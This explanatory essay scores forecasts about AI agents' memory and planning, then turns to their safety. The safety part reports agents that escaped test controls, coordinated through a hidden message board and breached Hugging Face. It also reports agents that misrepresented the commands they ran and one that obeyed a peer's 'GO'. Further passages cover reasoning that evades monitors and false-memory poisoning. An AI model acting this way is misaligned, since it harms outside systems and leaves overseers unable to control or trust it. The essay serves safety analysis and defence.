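Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it looked. Douglas then predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer's January article *Teaching AI to learn*. Some readers wondered whether Anthropic's researchers knew something that others didn't.

The article also quotes sceptics. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought Google's Nested Learning probably just made a model "forget a little bit less". Liu wanted a system that could collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was solving, and learn the answer without overwriting older knowledge. Ali Behrouz, who led the Nested Learning work, also doubted it was enough. Karpathy, who had predicted three months earlier that agents would take a decade, thought the field was three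 to five big papers away from a solution.

Douglas didn't define "satisfying", but the forecast will probably fail under any strict definition. Learning by updating the model's weights has worked mainly in small research models, and agents that rely on notes or past transcripts still make only modest gains. Someone who would be satisfied with useful notes could argue that Douglas was half right.

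Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that the technology had progressed about as expected, give or take a year or two. He was speaking about AI in general, so his remark does not show that any forecast about memory was correct.

Other forecasts give a direction but no date. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that notes and context can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, and calls this the default path if no breakthrough arrives. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning in the weights may be closer than people assume. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with a method he helped develop, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously.

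In September 2025, traders on a small prediction market, *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?*, put the chance at 40%. To count, a breakthrough must come from a new idea, not just larger models, and must work in general language models. An impressive paper isn't enough. Titans and Nested Learning therefore don't seem to qualify. But a model with frozen weights could qualify if it got much better at learning from mistakes in its context, so the 40% isn't a forecast of learning in the weights. People had traded less than 1,000 units of play money on the market, which makes the figure weak evidence of what informed people believed.

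### The forecasts scored

The table covers only forecasts about these functions. The fifth column gives the furthest of three tests that each function has passed: it works in a demonstration, the same agent performs better with it than without it in a controlled comparison, or people trust it to run unattended.

| Date | Forecaster | Function | Predicted time | Furthest test passed by December 2026 | Forecast |
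|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Mowshowitz | Agents with important economic effects | GPT-4.5-class model, or about a year | Comparison, in programming | Model about right, year too early |
| April 2023 | Herd | Memory and executive function | No long delays, but not weeks | Comparison | Too early |
| 2023 | Newman | Long-term memory inside the network | After one or more breakthroughs | Comparison, in small research models | Open |
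| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner | Removing models' handicaps | By 2027 | Comparison, for reasoning | Partly right so far |
| 2025 | Herd | Memory for agents | No breakthrough needed | Comparison, for notes | Right for notes |
| 2025 | Douglas and Bricken | Reliable computer use | End of 2026 | Demonstration | Probably wrong |
| 2025 | *AI 2027* | Frequent training on real work | Early 2027 | Comparison, in a small research model | Open |
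| June 2025 | Patel | A business's taxes, start to finish | 2028, even odds | Demonstration, for parts of the job | Open |
| June 2025 | Patel | Learning a job as a person does | 2032, even odds | Comparison, with modest gains | Open |
| June 2025 | *AI 2027* author | Learning a job as a person does | End of 2028, even odds | Comparison, with modest gains | Open |
| 2025 | Lambert | Better context, then rapid adaptation | 2026, then 2027 | Comparison, for better context | First part right |
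| October 2025 | Karpathy | Agents fit to hire | About 2035 | Demonstration | Open |
| By January 2026 | Douglas | Continual learning | 2026 | Comparison, with modest gains | Probably wrong |

The judgment on computer use is based on indirect evidence, because Epoch AI's tasks didn't include tax returns. But an agent that falls short of an employee on all of those tasks probably can't do a company's taxes reliably.

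No function in the table has passed the third test in general. People leave agents to watch prices or run software tests, but in those jobs a mistake does little harm or a program catches it.

Judging even-odds forecasts takes many of them from the same person, because a single outcome can't show whether the odds were good. Patel, for example, gave even odds that an AI would learn jobs the way a person does by 2032. If one did so in 2029, 2032 would still have been a reasonable middle estimate, because Patel gave half the probability to earlier dates.

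### Where the dates came from

Aschenbrenner and the *AI 2027* forecasters extended measured trends, so other people can check their forecasts each year and see early when one is going wrong, as happened in August 2025. But this method works only for what the trend measures. Unhobbling has no unit, as computing power does, so nobody can say how much of it is left or how fast it is happening.

These forecasts depend heavily on details. The *AI 2027* author moved their forecast from 2027 to 2028 before publication, citing improvements to the forecasting model, METR measurements that made steady exponential growth look more plausible than accelerating growth, and 2025 agents that were slightly worse than expected.

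Patel relied on comparisons with earlier technology. Computer use in 2025 seemed to be about where language was with GPT-2, and GPT-4 came four years after GPT-2. The same pace would give 2029, but better starting models, more researchers and more computing power might save some time. For learning on the job, Patel noted that GPT-1 was only seven years old and that the next seven years could bring as much change. This comparison shows that a solution by 2032 is plausible, but gives little reason to prefer 2032 to 2029 or 2037, because progress on language is weak evidence of how hard continual learning is.

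Newman, Constantin and Liu listed missing parts. Such a list helps explain why a demonstration doesn't yet work in practice, but it is difficult to turn into a date. Suppose an agent needs five new parts, and each has an 80% chance of arriving by 2030, independently of the others. The chance that all five arrive is 0.8⁵, or 33%. But one advance can supply several parts, and engineers can work around others. Newman expected that memory would have to be inside the network, for example, but agents have made considerable use of ordinary files.

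Karpathy's ten-year estimate was a judgement based on about 15 years of watching predictions succeed and fail. At OpenAI, he had worked on agents that used a keyboard and mouse, long before language models were good enough to make them work. AutoGPT was similarly premature in 2023. Karpathy gave no calculation for the ten years, saying only that the problems seemed solvable but difficult, and that "it just feels like a decade".

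### How far a doubling time moves the date

According to the time-horizon data, the best agents in September 2026 could complete about half of software tasks that take a person a 40-hour week. The same data allow an estimate of when agents will complete 80%, 90% or 99% of them.

If the horizon doubles every $D$ months, the time it takes to grow from $H_0$ to $H_1$ is:

$$T = D \log_2 \frac{H_1}{H_0}$$

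GPT-5's 80% horizon was about 0.18 times its 50% horizon. If the latest agents have a curve of the same shape, their 50% horizon has to double 2.5 times, from 40 hours to about 220, before they complete 80% of week-long tasks. The table uses a recent doubling time of 3.6 months and the longer-run figure of 196 days, or 6.4 months.

| Success on week-long software tasks | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 6.4 months |
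|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.5 | June 2027 | January 2028 |
| 90% | 3.9 | November 2027 | October 2028 |
| 99% | 8.1 | February 2029 | January 2031 |

The choice of doubling time moves the forecast date for 80% success by seven months and the date for 99% by almost two years. The required success rate matters at least as much. Someone who needs 80% success might have a suitable agent in 2027, while someone who needs 99% might wait until 2029 or 2031, depending on the doubling time.

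The tax work in Patel's forecast involves websites and email, so the software horizon overstates how long a task agents could complete. In 2025, horizons for tasks on a screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, so they needed 5.3 to 6.6 more doublings to reach the same length. If that gap still held and both horizons grew at the same rate, agents would complete half of week-long screen tasks between April 2028 and April 2030. The gap has probably narrowed, which would make those dates earlier. Patel's 2028 therefore looks reasonable, while the end of 2026 looks much too early.

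Past data give some idea of how well this method works. GPT-5 had a horizon of 3.6 hours in August 2025. Over the 13 months to September 2026, METR's three doubling times would have predicted very different results:

- every 196 days, from models since 2019: 15 hours
- every 131 days, from models since 2023: 29 hours
- every 89 days, from models since 2024: 79 hours

The result was about 40 hours, between the two faster trends. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that extending the trend gave a better forecast than assuming a slowdown, but also that a forecaster could easily have been wrong by a factor of two or more.

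### What the errors have in common

Early forecasters mistook having a component for being able to use it. AutoGPT could store and retrieve memories in its first weeks, so the only remaining work seemed to be improving the scaffold, the code around the model. But the models chose poor actions, failed to use what they retrieved and assessed their results incorrectly. Better models fixed more of these problems than better scaffolds did, so forecasts based on how fast programmers could improve a scaffold left out the larger source of progress.

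Expectations for planning erred in the opposite direction and were too low. None of these forecasters gave a date for planning by itself, and Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models couldn't plan. Within months, o1-preview solved nearly all of their standard block puzzles. The advance came from training on problems with checkable answers, which probably also explains why forecasts for programming, such as Cotra's, have tended to be too slow. On-the-job learning lacks such answers, because a client may take months to find out whether advice was good. Fast progress in programming is therefore weak evidence that on-the-job learning will improve as quickly.

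Several forecasts were too vague to be proven wrong. "Long delays", "satisfying" and "agent" could each apply to anything from a demonstration to a system that works like an employee. Patel's two bets are more useful than most because they specify a particular job and a standard for doing it.

The people with the shortest forecasts tended to work at companies that sell AI. Douglas, Bricken and Brockman all named 2025 or 2026, while Patel and Karpathy, who didn't work at those companies, named 2028 or later. Company staff may know about unpublished results, which is a reason to take their dates seriously, but they also have a commercial interest in optimism. In this small group, any inside knowledge doesn't seem to have made the forecasts for memory or computer use more accurate.

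## What do memory and planning change about an agent's safety?

Memory makes safety tests less informative, because an agent that has worked for three months may behave differently from the one its developers tested. In experiments, agents leaked private information and exposed passwords more often as they accumulated harmless memories. People can read an agent's written plans and notes, which partly makes up for the less informative tests. But in the most serious incident so far, no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning while they broke into another company's systems.

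### The case for building agents early

In April 2023, Mowshowitz argued that it was better to turn language models into agents right away than to wait. Keeping models as tools that only answer questions might have been safer, but AutoGPT had shown that people would turn them into agents anyway. If people did so only once models were very capable, dangerous agents would appear suddenly, which he called an "agent overhang". Building weak agents first would provide warnings, or "fire alarms", while mistakes did little harm. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano similarly argued that publishing what agents can and can't do reduces risk, even if it attracts more investment in them.

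Mowshowitz's argument depends on danger growing gradually enough to give warnings and on people acting on them. An incident in July 2026 tested both assumptions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in a hacking test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

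The trouble had started in May, when agents in separate training runs began using a shared internal service as makeshift memory. They left notes that other agents found, and the service became a message board. An OpenAI team noticed the activity late that month, but the people who handled an outage of the service in July didn't know about the board. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new board, and within days they were attacking Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs or failed to act on them.

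After the breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It also wrote clearer rules for when staff must report a problem and who can stop a run. Mowshowitz had similarly urged people in 2023 to say in advance which results would alarm them.

The danger also grew less gradually than his argument requires. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that six months earlier, a typical case of cheating involved one agent editing a test or opening an answer file. This time, she and other outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had cooperated, and 700 of them took part in the attack. Cotra fears that future agents will hide such activity better, so there may not be another warning this clear.

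METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That would help people use the warnings they get. But nobody can observe what would have happened if developers had held back from building agents, so nobody can tell from the incident whether starting early made things safer overall.

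### Reading an agent's plans and notes

In 2023, Herd argued for the safety of these agents on the grounds that they did much of their thinking in plain language. AutoGPT passed only text between its model calls, so a person could read its goal, plan and notes, and could stop the program to change them. The prompt could also include rules against causing harm, and the scaffold could send any plan that seemed to break those rules to a person for review.

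Herd objected that the text might not reflect the computation that produced it, and that there would soon be far too much of it for people to read. A commenter on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* doubted that agents would keep working in readable steps, and expected developers to train them on whole tasks by reinforcement learning. The commenter was largely right, because most planning now happens in the model's private reasoning. That reasoning is still mostly text, so the question is how far anyone can trust it.

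*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists three ways written reasoning can mislead, each of which needs its own test. The examples below use the Lisbon trip to illustrate each way.

| Problem | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The text justifies a choice made for another reason | The agent picks the first hotel on the list, then praises its location | Reorder the list, and see whether the choice changes and the text admits why |
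| Writing the text helps the model compute, but the text doesn't describe the computation | The agent writes about the weather while working out the fares | Change or remove the text, and see whether the answers get worse |
| The wording carries hidden information | The order of the adjectives records a price | Reword the text, and see whether the answers get worse |

Text that fails one of these tests could still help a monitor, which is software that checks an agent's work for signs of misbehaviour. For example, an agent might give false reasons for choosing a hotel but still write that it plans to exceed the budget. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) therefore treats faithfulness and usefulness to a monitor as separate questions.

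The newest models are harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and includes less incriminating information in it. Davies and Bearman add that Astra can do many more tasks without any written reasoning. Google DeepMind also found its latest model harder to monitor, though its reasoning was still readable and informative. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary from September 2026, predicts that within a year this kind of monitoring will very probably no longer serve its current purpose.

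That forecast may be too pessimistic. OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes mostly from tests where it was told to, and OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text. OpenAI also considers Astra better behaved than its predecessor, partly because monitoring flagged about half as many serious problems in a simulation of 54,000 coding tasks. But if the monitor relied on the model's reasoning, some of that drop could have come from Astra's reasoning revealing less.

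In the Hugging Face incident, one agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized". OpenAI had monitors that could read such reasoning but hadn't switched them on for these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

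Herd's second objection applied too, since agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board in less than a week. Software can read that much, but it depends on accurate records, and in about 7% of the transcripts that Cotra and her colleagues studied, an agent had pretended to run one command while running another.

Memory files may stay readable to humans for longer than an agent's private reasoning does. A later session has no access to the computation behind a note, so anything the agent passes on through the note has to be written in it. The note can still leave out the agent's reasons or use shorthand that only a model can interpret. Researchers could check for hidden content by rewording an agent's notes and seeing whether its work gets worse.

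### How a new belief can change what a rule means

In 2025, Herd identified a safety problem that remains even if an agent is honest and its notes are clear. According to *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, an agent can keep the same values but apply them differently because of something it has learned. Herd's example is an agent that changes its mind about what counts as a person. It might go like this:

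1. Developers test an agent that has to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people. It takes "people" to mean human beings, and it passes.
2. Months later, the agent concludes that some AI systems are people too, and saves this in its memory.
3. A user asks it to delete an old AI assistant. The agent retrieves the belief and refuses, just as it would refuse to hurt a human.

The weights and the rule haven't changed since the test, but the test couldn't have revealed the refusal. People change in similar ways, as when a child learns where meat comes from and becomes a vegetarian.

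Herd expects most new beliefs to be harmless, since they only help an agent pursue its existing goals. But an agent stores its idea of a person the same way it stores which folder reports belong in, so it is hard to block risky beliefs without losing useful ones. An agent that reflects on its beliefs might also make them more consistent over time. Herd calls this "value crystallization" and thinks it could make the agent either safer or more dangerous.

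The evidence in 2025 was anecdotal, such as accounts of chatbots that began to claim they were self-aware. Herd proposed testing the idea in simple text worlds, where even a fairly incompetent agent could form new beliefs.

One episode from the Hugging Face incident resembles what Herd described. An agent recognised that it shouldn't harm a real company's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on a shared message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. Its belief about who could authorise the attack had changed, though its rule against unauthorised harm may not have. Other agents read the board and refused to take part.

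### How behaviour changes as memory builds up

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured whether harmless memories make agents less safe. When they ran an agent on old emails from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, violations rose over time even without memory, because the later emails were more sensitive. Counting unsafe replies over time therefore isn't enough to measure memory's effect.

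They therefore gave agents the same 40 requests after every 200 interactions, without letting them remember the requests. They counted a reply as a violation caused by memory only if it met three conditions:

- An automated judge found the reply unsafe.
- The same model gave a safe reply without memory.
- The unsafe content came from something in the memory.

In simulated medical and university offices, agents that searched widely through old memories eventually broke the rules on about 30 to 50% of requests. An agent that kept only recent memories mostly broke them on 10 to 20%. These rates overstate the everyday risk, because the researchers chose requests that had already caused trouble in a trial run. With randomly chosen requests, the rates were lower but still rose. Shuffling the order of past interactions didn't remove the rise, so the main cause was what the memory contained.

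Summaries caused some of the failures. In one case, the agent's memory held two emails about redundancy pay, one promising an employee £15,000 and the other promising a colleague £25,000. A summary combined these into a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000.

The researchers also tested OpenClaw and a similar program on 20 programming jobs. Each agent had a saved note describing a routine that could expose passwords. Adding up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless notes made agents more likely to expose them in all seven combinations of model and program. GPT-5.4's rate rose to 10% (two jobs) in OpenClaw and 30% (six jobs) in the other program. No agent pointed out the danger. The extra notes may have distracted the models from safety instructions or made handling passwords seem routine, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between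 these explanations.

None of these agents revised its idea of a person or anything comparable. The results support Herd's practical point that testing an agent with an empty memory doesn't show how it will behave later, but they don't support the stronger claim that its values will change in practice.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) comes a little closer to that claim. Its agents could learn from memory to use shortcuts that had coincided with success, even when those shortcuts didn't serve the user. In one test, an agent's safety held steady until it collapsed at round 60, so a check at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites a simulation in which behaviour drifted significantly after about 1,000 interactions, but treats the number as very rough.

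Compaction could also drop a safety rule, such as "ask before spending more than €200", if the agent's only record of it is in the conversation. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (2026) cites three papers from 2026 on what compaction loses. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests detecting such changes by comparing the embedding of an agent's memory with that of a trusted record. This should catch large changes but might miss small, important ones, because "ask before buying" and "buy without asking" could have similar embeddings.

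### False memories and how to defend against them

An attacker can also plant a false memory. For example, the agent planning the Lisbon trip might hold a false note that the traveller has approved all purchases from a certain seller. *Always-On Agents* points out that such an entry may have no effect until long after the attacker has gone. Checking each new request doesn't solve the problem, because the false information is already in the store.

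One defence is to record where each entry came from. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes stores that save an entry's source, version, sensitivity and date when the agent writes it. The scaffold could then trace the note about purchases to a web page and require the traveller's approval before paying. *MoM* (2026) also tracks whether each entry is still valid. Such records wouldn't stop an agent from trusting the wrong source, as the one that obeyed "GO" did, so OpenAI is also training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

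Another defence is to review memories before they can do harm. *DriftGuard* (2026) compares pairs of runs to measure how a memory changes the agent's next action, and then whether that change affects security or the finished task. The second measurement matters because good memories also change the agent's actions.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a faster check that examines the request and the retrieved memories before the agent replies. It caught 97% of violations in the medical office and 98% in the university office. Their other figures imply that roughly half of its warnings in the medical office and three in five in the university office were false alarms. If the scaffold ignored the memory after every warning, the agent would often lose useful information needlessly.

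Deleting a false entry or correcting an outdated one can leave behind conclusions based on it. Some systems also keep entries marked as withdrawn, and *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) examines whether systems stop using such entries. Proving that an agent has forgotten something remains an unsolved problem. Good records can interfere with deletion, because an entry's full history may contain the information that someone wanted to remove.

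Rollback restores the whole memory to an earlier state. *Always-On Agents* calls it the rarest capability in the systems it surveys, and warns that attackers could misuse it. Rollback can't undo what the agent has already done. If the agent paid the seller on Tuesday, restoring Monday's notes won't get the traveller's money back.
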